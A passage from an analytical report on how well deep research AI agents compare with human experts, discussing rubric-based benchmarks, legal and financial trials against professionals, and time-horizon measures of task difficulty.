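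Expert A's article scores 100%, expert B 50% and the agent 37.5%. The agent is 62.5 points behind the article but only 12.5 behind expert B. If expert B had met seven of the eight criteria instead of four, the agent would be 50 points behind and clearly worse than an expert. The agent scores 37.5% in both cases, so we can't tell from its score alone how it compares with a second expert.

A real task has a similar problem. LongCat's report on managing investment portfolios had ten subsections on classical theories alone, but it lost credit for leaving out CPPI, a strategy for protecting a portfolio's minimum value. Some specialists would consider this a serious omission, while others might also leave CPPI out.

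The agents also had far less time. The articles took weeks or months to write, while a standard research product usually works for less than an hour. Even if the agents fell well short of the articles, they could still do better than an expert with only an afternoon.

Contamination, on the other hand, could make the agents look better than they are. The source articles are openly available, and the benchmark doesn't block later papers that cite them. The true gap could therefore be larger or smaller than the measured one.

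### Are the criteria essential?

The developers have a reasonable answer to the objection about a second expert. Each criterion is supposed to cover something essential to the question, so agents don't have to reproduce everything in an article. Specialists reviewed the criteria with this in mind. The articles should also reflect more than one person's opinion, because peer reviewers or editors had checked them. If a fact is essential, a second expert would include it too, and an agent that leaves it out has made a mistake.

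This is convincing for some criteria. A report on Japan's elderly population that leaves out how many elderly people there will be is incomplete, whoever writes it. It is less convincing for 53 facts per task. Under the developers' instructions, reviewers could also keep facts that were only "genuinely supportive", a much lower standard than essential.

The review was also fairly quick. If it took 400 hours, that is about three hours per task, or two and a half minutes per criterion. ResearchRubrics took about 28 hours per task, although its criteria had to be written from scratch. The specialists also started from a list drawn up by a model. The developers warn that other benchmarks risk anchoring bias when experts only review a model's criteria, because people tend to stay close to what they have been shown. Their method reduces this risk by taking the content from an expert's article,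 but a reviewer may still find it hard to call a fact unnecessary after reading it in a good article.

Peer review doesn't solve the problem either, because reviewers check whether an article is sound, not whether every other sound article would contain the same facts. Agreement between experts probably also depends on the subject. Two surveys of software for scheduling computing tasks would have a lot in common, but two essays on how the pianist Mary Lou Williams performed the jazz canon, the subject of another source article, might share very little.

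The criteria are still useful for comparing agents, because every agent is graded against the same list. But the gap between an agent's score and 100% doesn't measure how far the agent is from an expert.

### How to measure the gap

Scoring independent experts' reports on the same criteria would settle the question. For each of 20 sampled tasks, two specialists in the subject could each write a report without access to the source article. They would have a fixed amount of time, such as two working days, and the same public sources as the agents. The judge would score the experts' and agents' reports with authorship hidden, and specialists would check some of its verdicts. At 25 cents per report, automatic scoring of the 40 human reports would cost about $10, so nearly all the expense would be the experts' time.

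The result could change what today's scores mean. LongCat's 51% would be far below the independent experts if they averaged 90%, but almost level with them if they averaged 55%. The two experts' scores would also show how much specialists differ on the same task.

A cheaper first test could use articles that already exist. Two of the benchmark's source articles, by different teams, review metals for wiring in advanced computer chips. A developer could score each article against the criteria drawn from the other, leaving out criteria that fit only the other article's question. One pair wouldn't prove much, but the developer could look for similar pairs in other fields.

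Developers could also draw criteria from several reports instead of one. *RubricAtlas* (2026) combines criteria from expert reports on different subjects of the same type and groups them by the kind of analysis they require. This reduces the influence of any one writer's preferences. But criteria that fit many subjects are bound to be more general, so they are likely to be better for checking whether a market report includes a demand forecast than whether the forecast is right.

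## Trials of agents against working professionals

The most direct way to compare agents with experts is to give both the same questions and have other experts grade the answers. Researchers have rarely done this, and most of the published studies tested systems that are now outdated. The best evidence comes from law, where AI products with search scored somewhat higher than lawyers on short research questions in mid-2025. There is less evidence on long reports, but professionals did better in the main study, which was in finance.

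### What a fair trial needs

Suppose a retailer wants to know whether an agent or a market analyst would write the better report on the Japan question. A fair trial would meet five conditions:

1. The agent and the analysts get the same question, including the reader, length and format. Otherwise an analyst may write three pages for a busy manager and lose to an agent's twenty.
2. They can use the same sources and have the same deadline, such as two working days. The agent may finish in half an hour, but giving the analysts only half an hour would test their speed more than their skill.
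3. Several professionals take part, and the study describes their experience.
4. Other specialists grade the reports without knowing who wrote them. The reports need the same layout, since a list of 100 links could give an agent away.
5. The results come with a margin of error that allows for differences between people as well as between questions.

Researchers easily overlook the last condition. If professionals' average scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of $m$ professionals has a standard error of at least $10/\sqrt{m}$ points. With three people, that is 5.8 points. Asking them more questions measures those three people more precisely, but it can't bring the error in estimating their profession's average below 5.8 points.

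### Lawyers against research tools

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) comes closest to meeting these conditions. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, collected 200 questions on US law from a group of law firms, with reference answers and sources. Lawyers supplied by a US law firm, who had experience doing legal research for clients, had two weeks to answer and could use any research tool except generative AI. In July 2025, Vals AI put the same questions to ChatGPT and three specialised legal products.

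At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who had written it. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited legal sources for 40%, and presentation for 10%. The lawyers scored 69%. Kahn (2025) reports in *The problem with ‘human in the loop’ AI?* that ChatGPT scored 74%, Midpage 76%, Alexi 77% and Counsel Stack 78%.

The study meets the conditions on questions and blind grading well. It is weaker on the professionals, because they all came through one firm and the study doesn't report how many there were or their years of experience. It also reports no margin of error. If only three or four lawyers took part, a lead of 5 to 9 points could be due to which lawyers they happened to be.

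One pair of figures in the study is also hard to accept. The AI products' average beat the lawyers on 150 questions, by a mean of 31 points, while the lawyers' mean lead on the questions they won was 9 points. If these were simple averages over all 200 questions, the products would be ahead by

$$\frac{150 \times 31 - 50 \times 9}{200} = 21 \text{ points},$$

but their overall scores put them only about 7 points ahead. The overall scores are the safer figures to use.

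Two of the sample questions show where each side lost points. One asked whether the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer-protection and antitrust agency, has jurisdiction over non-profit organisations. The lawyers answered briefly, left out most of the exceptions and scored 18%, while the AI products scored 80% to 100%. The other asked about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed broker in California. The lawyers recognised that this was about selling securities and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, because they either mistook it for a real estate question or missed the right provision.

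The first example suggests that part of the AI products' lead came from length. The lawyers scored zero less often than the products but more often got only partial credit. Vals AI suggests that the lawyers wrote short, commercially focused answers that omitted parts of the reference answer. A client might prefer such an answer, but the omissions can matter. The lawyers did better than the products on four of the ten types of question, especially where the work called for context or judgement.

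The study's main limitation for this report is that it didn't test deep research agents. As far as Vals AI knew, none of the legal products had deep research when it collected the answers, and ChatGPT answered with ordinary web search. Most questions also needed only a short answer. Every participant had trouble with the one question that required a survey of all 50 states. Counsel Stack timed out, Alexi relied on an incomplete secondary source, and ChatGPT and the lawyers were correct but cited weak sources.

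The choice of products is another weakness. Kahn reports criticism that the study left out widely used tools such as Harvey and CoCounsel. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* also notes that the market leaders are absent. Vals AI lets companies withdraw before publication, and according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part but didn't want its results made public. A company is more likely to withdraw after a bad result than a good one, so the published scores may overstate how well legal AI products perform as a group. Vals AI also has a customer relationship with at least one participant, though the blind grading limits how much this could affect the scores.

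In an earlier Vals AI study, from February 2025, however, lawyers did better than AI at research in EDGAR, the US database of company filings, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*. Only one AI tool entered that category, so the result is weak evidence about AI tools in general.

### Newer systems, but no lawyers

Vals AI has since built a harder test, *Legal Research Bench* (2026), with tasks more like those of a deep research agent. Each agent can search case law and the web, read documents and work for up to three hours. Practising lawyers wrote the questions, with a model answer and a rubric for each. One question is whether a haulage company can stop paying the lease on two refrigerated trailers after their compressors fail and the manufacturer goes bankrupt.

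On 5 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the leaderboard, answering 116 of the 208 private questions correctly (55.77%). Muse Spark 1.3 Max, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each answered 115 correctly (55.29%). Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released in February, scored 20.67% in the same harness. A gain that large within a year is a good reason to consider the 2025 comparison with lawyers out of date.

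But Legal Research Bench has no lawyer baseline. Its 55.77% can't be set against the 69% that lawyers scored in 2025 either, because an answer now counts only if it meets every item in the rubric. The average rubric has 9.35 items. If an agent meets each item with probability $q$ and the items are independent, its chance of meeting them all is roughly $q^{9.35}$:

| Share of items met | Share of questions passed |
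|---:|---:|
| 90% | 37% |
| 94% | 56% |
| 97% | 75% |

Lawyers would therefore score well below the best agents if they left out 10% of the required points, but well above them if they left out 3%. These figures are rough because real omissions tend to cluster in hard questions, but they show how sensitive the comparison would be to small omissions. The 2025 lawyers tended to write short answers, which could lower their scores a lot under this rule.

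The judge, GPT-5.4, agreed with the majority of three expert reviewers 87.4% of the time, compared with an average of 83.4% for a single reviewer, which is good support for using it to compare agents. The agents do worst on questions where authorities conflict or the law differs between jurisdictions. Across all the models, the pass rate on these questions was 20.7%, against 28.4% overall. Most of the 2025 participants, including the lawyers, also did worse on questions that covered several jurisdictions.

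Newer results also show strong scores without a human comparison. OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (17 November 2026) describes the legal configuration of its Astra model as a top performer on Legal Research Bench. The claim is only about its rank among AI systems.

### Financial analysts

CFA Institute's *Outperformed by AI* (2025) offers weak evidence for the claim in its title. Its author, a portfolio manager, had six AI models analyse the strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats of three companies, and compared the results with the consensus of professional analysts. The post concludes that some models exceeded the analysts in depth and specificity. Gemini's deep research mode ranked first, and the best models took 10 to 15 minutes.

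The post ranks the models but gives no score for the analysts, and it doesn't state who graded the work or whether the graders knew who wrote it. The analysts apparently didn't do the task, since a market consensus is not a set of reports written to the same instructions. The three companies were also the most favourably rated in their regions. Analysts who recommend a share have less reason to dwell on its weaknesses, so a model told to list them will easily find some that the consensus lacks. A strong result on three companies chosen this way doesn't show that agents are better than analysts.

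*Deep FinResearch Bench* is much more useful, because it scores reports that professionals had actually sold to investors. Researchers at the bank JPMorganChase collected 100 reports by two firms on 25 large American companies. They then had four deep research products write reports on the same companies and quarters, with instructions to follow the firms' structure. These are the results for one of the firms, which the paper calls Firm A:

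| Measure | Firm A | OpenAI | Gemini | Grok | Perplexity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Quality of the report (1 to 4) | 2.84 | 2.02 | 2.31 | 2.02 | 2.12 |
| Error in revenue forecasts (%) | 10.64 | 24.73 | 22.63 | 18.65 | 23.92 |
| Error in free cash flow forecasts (%) | 51.93 | 18.54 | 9.51 | 12.58 | 15.64 |
| Overall forecast error (%) | 17.14 | 21.52 | 23.05 | 17.49 | 27.56 |
| Right direction for the share price after six months (%) | 53.3 | 76.9 | 61.9 | 61.8 | 71.8 |

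On quality, the analysts' largest leads over Gemini, the best agent overall, were in coherence (3.00 against 2.20) and depth (3.73 against 3.00). They were slightly behind Gemini in explaining their assumptions. GPT-5 scored the reports' quality, and it agreed with financial experts on 80% of pairs of reports. But the published agreement figures cover only the agents' reports, so they don't show whether GPT-5 is equally reliable on the analysts' reports. It may, for example, favour or penalise a professional house style.

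The forecasts are a better test because nobody has to judge them. If the forecast is $F$ and the actual figure is $A$, the error is

$$\frac{|A-F|}{(|A|+|F|)/2}.$$

For example, a forecast of 110 for an actual figure of 100 has an error of 9.5%. The analysts were clearly better on revenue, operating income and net income, and much worse on free cash flow, the cash left after a company has paid for its operations and investments. Their overall lead over Grok depends on how the six forecast measures are combined. With a plain average, Grok is slightly ahead, with an error of 17.1% compared with the analysts' 18.3%.

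The agents' better record on share prices calls for more caution. The researchers produced the agents' reports after the analysts published theirs, and in some cases after the companies announced their results. They told the agents to use only information from before the publication date, and nearly all the citations complied. But an agent can see a later article in its search results and use it without citing it. The samples may also be small, because the measure leaves out every recommendation to hold. OpenAI's 76.9% would fit 10 out of 13, and Firm A's 53.3% would fit 8 out of 15.

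The analysts also had far more time than the agents, and may have had private data and contacts at the companies. The study is therefore a fair comparison of the products an investor could buy, but not of skill under equal conditions. The agents ran on models from 2025, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study is evidence that good analysts wrote better reports than those agents, but it doesn't show whether they would still beat the agents of late 2026.

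### Scientists and Wikipedia

Two older studies of scientific literature are more favourable to agents. FutureHouse compared PaperQA2 with biologists on questions that required finding a detail in a paper. The biologists had or were studying for doctorates, and could use the internet freely. PaperQA2 answered 66.0% of all the questions correctly, and the biologists answered 67.7%. The agent was better at declining to answer when it hadn't found enough evidence, so 85.2% of the answers it did give were right, against 73.8% for the biologists. The biologists' scores had margins of error of around ten points either way.

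FutureHouse also used PaperQA2 to write articles about human genes and compared them with the Wikipedia articles on the same genes. Biologists checked individual statements without knowing which text they came from. About 14% of the agent's statements cited a source that didn't support them, compared with about 25% of Wikipedia's. The comparison was careful and well blinded, but it wasn't a trial against working professionals, because Wikipedia's writers are volunteers of unknown skill who wrote for general readers over many years, without a common brief.

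The OpenScholar study tested a system that answers questions from scientific papers. Experts wrote answers to 108 research questions, and other experts compared these with the system's answers. They preferred the version of OpenScholar based on GPT-4o 70% of the time, and a version based on a much smaller model 51% of the time. If each question counts as one independent comparison, the margin of error is about nine points either way, so the GPT-4o version was ahead of the experts and the smaller one was about level with them.

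OpenScholar's answers were much longer than the experts' and were preferred partly because they covered more. As with the lawyers, the result might have been different if both sides had written to the same length. The task was also to write only a few paragraphs, which is closer to a section of a literature review than to a complete report. Both studies date from 2024, so newer agents would probably do better.

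### General professional work

OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, has 1,320 tasks, such as writing a legal brief or an engineering plan, drawn from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created the tasks and did the work themselves. Other people from the same occupation then compared the human work with a model's without knowing which was which. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professionals in 47.6% of comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

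GDPval meets the conditions on experience and blind grading better than most of the studies above. But it provides little evidence about research, because many of its tasks come with the files needed to do them, and the headline scores don't separate out the tasks that require a search for sources. An analyst who is given a folder of Japanese spending data to turn into a presentation skips the first half of the Japan question, which is finding the data. A successor, GDPval-AA, uses an automatic judge to compare models with each other, so it covers newer systems but adds no new comparison with people.

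### Studies in which experts only grade

In some studies that people cite as comparisons with experts, no expert did the task, and experts only rated the agents' reports. Their ratings show whether the reports impress people who know the subject, but the experts had to compare each report with work they remembered or imagined.

Understanding AI's *These experts were stunned by OpenAI Deep Research*, from February 2025, compared OpenAI's product with Google's. Nineteen readers, including an antitrust lawyer, a mechanical engineer and a medical researcher, each submitted a difficult question from their own field. They each received one report from each product, without being told which was which. Seven rated OpenAI's report at or near the level of an experienced professional, and 16 preferred it to Google's.

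With 19 people, the 95% interval for the first result runs from about 19% to 59%, which is too wide to show what share of experts would agree. The preference for OpenAI's product is clearer, with an interval of about 62% to 94%, but both products have changed models several times since. The readers also volunteered for the test and judged only one question each. They may not have checked the citations, and experts can miss false claims even when looking for them, as the specialists in the DeepFact study did.

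The medical evidence is of the same kind. In *DeepER-Med* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 11 biomedical experts assessed four systems' answers to 100 research questions, such as which signs of a certain eye disease appear first on a scan, without knowing which system had written each answer. They rated 77 of DeepER-Med's answers as highly accurate, compared with 69 for the best of the other three systems, which included OpenAI's deep research. They named DeepER-Med's answer best or joint best on 60 questions, and the next system's on 43.

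The DeepER-Med trial is good evidence that experts liked the system's answers, although its developers ran the trial and the experts who graded the answers had also supplied the questions. No medical researcher wrote a competing answer, so the trial does not show whether the system matches one.

Wang and colleagues come closer to such a comparison with eight real cancer cases. The system's conclusions agreed with clinicians' recommendations in seven. Even if these cases were typical, the 95% interval for the true rate of agreement would run from about 53% to 98%. Agreement also can't show that a system is better than a clinician, because any case where the system was right and the clinician wrong would count as a disagreement. A trial in medicine would need several clinicians or systematic reviewers to answer the same questions independently, and a separate panel to decide which answers were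 right.

Companies also run such reviews of their own products. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters had experienced attorneys review CoCounsel Legal on 50 complex tasks. Alexander is responsible for the product's reliability at Thomson Reuters, so the review is more useful as a guide to what the company tests than as independent evidence of quality.

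### Why trials are rare

The main obstacle to these trials is the cost of professionals' time. Suppose three analysts each answer 20 questions like the Japan one, with two working days for each report. That takes 960 hours. With two agents also answering every question, there are 100 reports to grade. If two specialists each spend an hour and a half on every report, as they did in DEER, grading adds 300 hours. At $100 an hour, the people cost $126,000, while 40 agent runs at $9 each cost $360. A cheaper trial has to use fewer people, fewer questions or shorter tasks, any of which makes the result less informative.

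The agents also change quickly, but Vals AI took three months to publish answers after collecting them, and *Deep FinResearch Bench*, which appeared in April 2026, tested agents from 2025. A researcher can rerun a benchmark on a new model in a day and reuse the old human answers, but specialists then have to grade the new reports alongside the old ones. The human answers go out of date as laws and statistics change.

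A third problem is access, because most professional research is confidential. The JPMorganChase researchers used a paid subscription to get investment bank reports, which banks usually reserve for clients. Companies that sell AI products can decline to take part, and professional firms have little to gain from a study that might show a $20 AI subscription outperforming their staff.

### Speed and cost beside quality

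A quality score alone doesn't tell a buyer whether to use an agent. An analyst who scores 80% after two days and an agent that scores 70% after ten minutes could both be the right choice, depending on the decision. The differences between agents are large too. These are some of the results on Legal Research Bench:

| Model | Questions passed | Cost per question | Time per question |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
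| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.77% | $8.74 | 52 minutes |
| Muse Spark 1.3 Max | 55.29% | $0.59 | 5 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.29% | $6.76 | 31 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.29% | $23.06 | 57 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.08% | $21.61 | 77 minutes |

Gemini beat Muse Spark by only one question out of 208, but it took about ten times as long and cost about fifteen times as much.

For a comparison with professionals, the cost of checking matters more than the cost of the run. Let $r$ be the cost of a run, $k$ the cost of checking the result, $p$ the share of results that are usable, and $h$ the cost of having a professional do the work. If a professional redoes every unusable report, the average cost of using the agent is

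$$r + k + (1-p)h,$$

which is less than $h$ only if $r + k < ph$. Suppose the work takes a professional ten hours at $100 an hour, a run costs $9 and 56% of the results are usable. The agent then saves money only if checking costs less than $551, or about five and a half hours. This assumes that the checker catches every unusable report and that none can be repaired. Repairs would make the agent more attractive, while missed errors could make it far more expensive than the formula suggests.

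Many firms will use an agent and a professional together, so a good trial would also include that combination. A litigator at the law firm Quinn Emanuel told Kahn that AI now writes first drafts there and junior lawyers check them. The order of the work can matter. Kahn describes a study of diagnosis in which doctors did best when ChatGPT gave the first opinion and they gave the second. When the doctors went first, the results were worse than ChatGPT's alone. A retailer could test the effect of order on the Japan question by having some analysts start from an agent's draft and others write their own report before seeing the agent's. It would need to record the hours each group spent and the quality of the final reports.

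## Measuring tasks by the hours a person would need

Researchers can measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. They give an agent tasks of many lengths and look at how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. This puts a two-minute lookup and a week-long market study on the same, easily understood scale.

### The time-horizon model

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, introduced this measure in March 2025 and has applied it mainly to software. The model it fitted to each agent's results amounts to

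$$\text{success} = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^b},$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs and $b$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The remaining number, $h$, is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time.

Suppose an agent has a horizon of 2 hours and $b = 1$. An 8-hour task is four times as long as the horizon, so the agent succeeds $1/(1+4) = 20\%$ of the time. A larger $b$ makes the agent more reliable on short tasks and less reliable on long ones:

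| Human time | Success if $b=1$ | Success if $b=2$ |
|---|---:|---:|
| 30 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 67% | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 6% |

Few people would delegate work to an agent that fails half the time, so the 80% horizon is often more useful. In the model, it equals $h/4^{1/b}$, or 30 minutes for the agent with $b=1$. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a $b$ of about 0.8 to 1.

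The horizon measures the time a person would need for a task, not the time an agent spends on it. An agent might take twenty minutes to finish a task that takes a person ten hours.

### METR's results

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks, from recognising a type of file in three seconds to speeding up a trading program in eight hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, compared with 2 seconds for 2019's GPT-2. Over the six years between the two models, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. It then grew about sixfold in nine months, or doubled every three and a half months, according to METR's January note on the measure's limits (2026).

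The figures for individual models are much less certain than the trend. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The intervals are wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge these models.

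Equal steps on the scale may not be equally hard either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Horizons also vary by subject. METR found that they were similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight. A software horizon of 12 hours therefore doesn't mean that an agent can do half of all 12-hour market studies.

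### Text-based work

No one seems to have published a 50% horizon, based on timed human work, for long, cited reports. The best evidence on writing in general comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had language models do more than 6,000 kinds of task from an official list of what American workers do. People with experience of each job rated the results from 1 to 9, where 7 meant a manager would accept the work without edits.

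The models passed 60% of the time on average, and making a task ten times as long lowered the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points. That corresponds to a $b$ of about 0.12 in the time-horizon model. An agent with a 2-hour horizon and a curve this flat would succeed on 46% of 8-hour tasks, instead of 20%. In about half of the job families, the relationship between length and success was not statistically significant.

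One common explanation for a steep curve is that long tasks have many steps that depend on each other, so one mistake ruins the result. This applies more to a program that has to run than to a report, which can contain a weak section and still be acceptable. The raters may also have missed errors that a test of a program would catch. Mertens and colleagues tested language models in general, so their results may not hold for deep research agents, which have to find their own sources.

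### OpenAI's expert-level evaluation

In February 2025, OpenAI published an internal evaluation of deep research on expert-level tasks. OpenAI charted the agent's pass rate against the estimated hours a person would need for a task and against the task's estimated economic value. The pass rate correlated more closely with economic value than with hours. OpenAI concluded that "the things that models find difficult are different to what humans find time-consuming".

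On the Japan question, for example, copying clothing expenditure from 40 years of household surveys could take a person a day, but an agent that can open the files would do it easily. Deciding whether people who are now 45 will spend like today's 70-year-olds may take an expert ten minutes, and an agent could easily get it wrong. Clients probably pay more for that kind of judgment, which could explain why value was the better guide.

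OpenAI (2025) charted the pass rates for tasks of 1–3, 4–6, 7–9 and 10 or more hours on a scale that ends at 25%, so the agent probably failed at least three quarters of the tasks in every group. The agent was based on a version of o3. If o3's software horizon of 110 minutes applied to research, the time-horizon model with $b=1$ would predict about 48% success on a 2-hour task. The apparently lower pass rate is a reason to doubt that software horizons carry over to research, although the two tests also had different standards for passing.

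OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of tasks, the size of the correlations or the method of estimating hours and value, so the result is only suggestive. Hours can be a poor guide to a model's success in software too. METR notes that on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price didn't correlate with the model's success rate, although the price should roughly reflect hours of work.

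### The 46% figure

In November 2026, headlines reported that OpenAI's agents could complete nearly half of research tasks that take people two to four hours. The figure comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes how coding agents are speeding up the company's own AI research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help:

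| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are tasks in AI development, not requests for cited reports, so a retailer can't infer from the 46% how often an agent would produce a good market report. Success depended heavily on the kind of task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

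The time-horizon model gives a rough summary of the improvement. Rearranging it gives $(t/h)^b = (1-p)/p$, where $p$ is the success rate. If the shorter tasks are represented by 3 hours and the longer ones by 6, the right-hand side for October is $0.54/0.46 \approx 1.17$ for the shorter tasks and $0.65/0.35 \approx 1.86$ for the longer ones. Doubling the task length multiplied this value by 1.58, so $b \approx 0.66$ and the horizon $h$ is about 2.4 hours. The same calculation for March gives a horizon of about 54 minutes.

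Some of this gain may not come from better agents. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they delegated and may have learned which tasks suit an agent. On the other hand, the measure excludes tasks that an agent finished with a little help. In an earlier OpenAI report, more than half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks needed a human to intervene at least once, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

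At 80% success, the October figures imply a horizon of about 17 minutes. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones at that success rate. This figure is rough because Naam extrapolated the benchmark horizons from other scores, and some of the tasks OpenAI's researchers delegated may have been impossible. But a large gap is plausible because benchmark tasks are usually self-contained and clearly defined.

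### Estimated hours and timed hours

OpenAI's figures rely on estimates of how long people would take, as do most claims about the time that deep research saves. The 19 readers who judged reports for Understanding AI in February 2025 also estimated how long a person would need to produce something comparable to OpenAI's reports. A majority said at least 10 hours, and four said a week. Understanding AI describes four of the cases in detail. The last column below assumes a 40-hour week:

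| Reader | Length of report | Estimated human time | Words per hour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Architect | 15,000 words | 6–8 hours or more | up to 2,500 |
| Antitrust lawyer | 8,000 words | 15–20 hours | 400–530 |
| Teacher | 12,000 words | A week | 300 |
| Mechanical engineer | 4,000 words | A week | 100 |

By these estimates, the architect's report would take far less time per word than the engineer's. The engineer's topic, how to build a hydrogen plant, may have been much harder than the architect's building-code checklist, but nobody timed a person on either one. A reader who sees only the finished report also has to guess how many searches, including unsuccessful ones, it would have taken.

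Timing people only partly solves the problem, because the result depends on who does the work. In a small METR experiment, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix software issues as the code's maintainers. At those ratios, a task that takes a maintainer 30 minutes would take a contractor 2.5 to 9 hours. For an agent with a 2-hour horizon and $b=1$, the model predicts 80% success using the maintainer's time and 18% to 44% using the contractor's. Agents' actual results in the experiment were consistent with the contractors' times. For the Japan question, the times of a demographer who reads Japanese and a generalist who doesn't could differ just as much.

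Estimated times can also distort a trend. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark that uses estimated times, and found that horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for similar models on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues suspect the estimates were too low for the easier tasks. METR's data has some of the same weakness, since 29% of the tasks that Nguyen and Fithian analysed have an expert's estimate instead of valid timings.

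### Reading time

Much of the human time in a literature review or market study is spent reading, which an agent does far faster. At eight minutes a page, a person would need about 15 hours just to read the 112 pages that WebWeaver saves in an average run. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) makes the general point that AI can quickly do some tasks that take people extremely long, so human time can't explain all differences in what AI can do.

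Suppose an analyst needs 16 hours for the Japan question: 9 for reading, 1 for choosing assumptions, and 6 for calculating and writing. If the client asks for twice as many sources, the reading time doubles and the total rises to 25 hours. For an agent with an 8-hour horizon and $b=1$, the model predicts that the chance of success falls from 33% to 24%. But the assumptions are no harder to choose, and the extra sources might even help, so the agent's true chance of success could stay the same or rise.

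### What counts as a pass

A time horizon also depends on the standard for success. An automatic test can check a program, but a person has to judge a report, and may accept a long, fluent one that isn't good. In the ratings that Mertens and colleagues collected, 60% of the models' answers were at least minimally sufficient, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better.

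Success falls so slowly with task length in these data that small changes in the standard greatly change the horizon. The fitted curves reach 50% at about 100 hours for minimally sufficient work and 2.6 hours for average work. For superior work, the curve would reach 50% only at a fraction of a second, which is meaningless. Claims that an agent can write "100-hour reports" and "2.6-hour reports" could therefore describe the same agent, judged by different standards.

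Readers outside their own field may also accept reports that a specialist would reject. *We're in Deep Research*, a collection of early reactions to OpenAI's product, includes one from a user who tried it on a subfield he knew well. He judged 90% of the result a coherent summary and 10% nonsense that a non-expert wouldn't notice.

METR has started to include more work that requires judgement. The November 2026 update to its measurements, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task was to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, though they continued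 to improve quickly on some other tasks.

A developer who wants a time horizon for reports should time several analysts on the same questions and record reading time separately from analysis and writing time. The developer should also set the pass mark before anyone sees a report, and have specialists apply it. Plotting success against total hours and against analysis hours would then show which predicts success better. Measuring a horizon at high reliability takes much more work. METR estimates that a 99% horizon would need about 300 varied tasks at each length, so timing just one analyst per task on ten-hour reports would take 3,000 hours.
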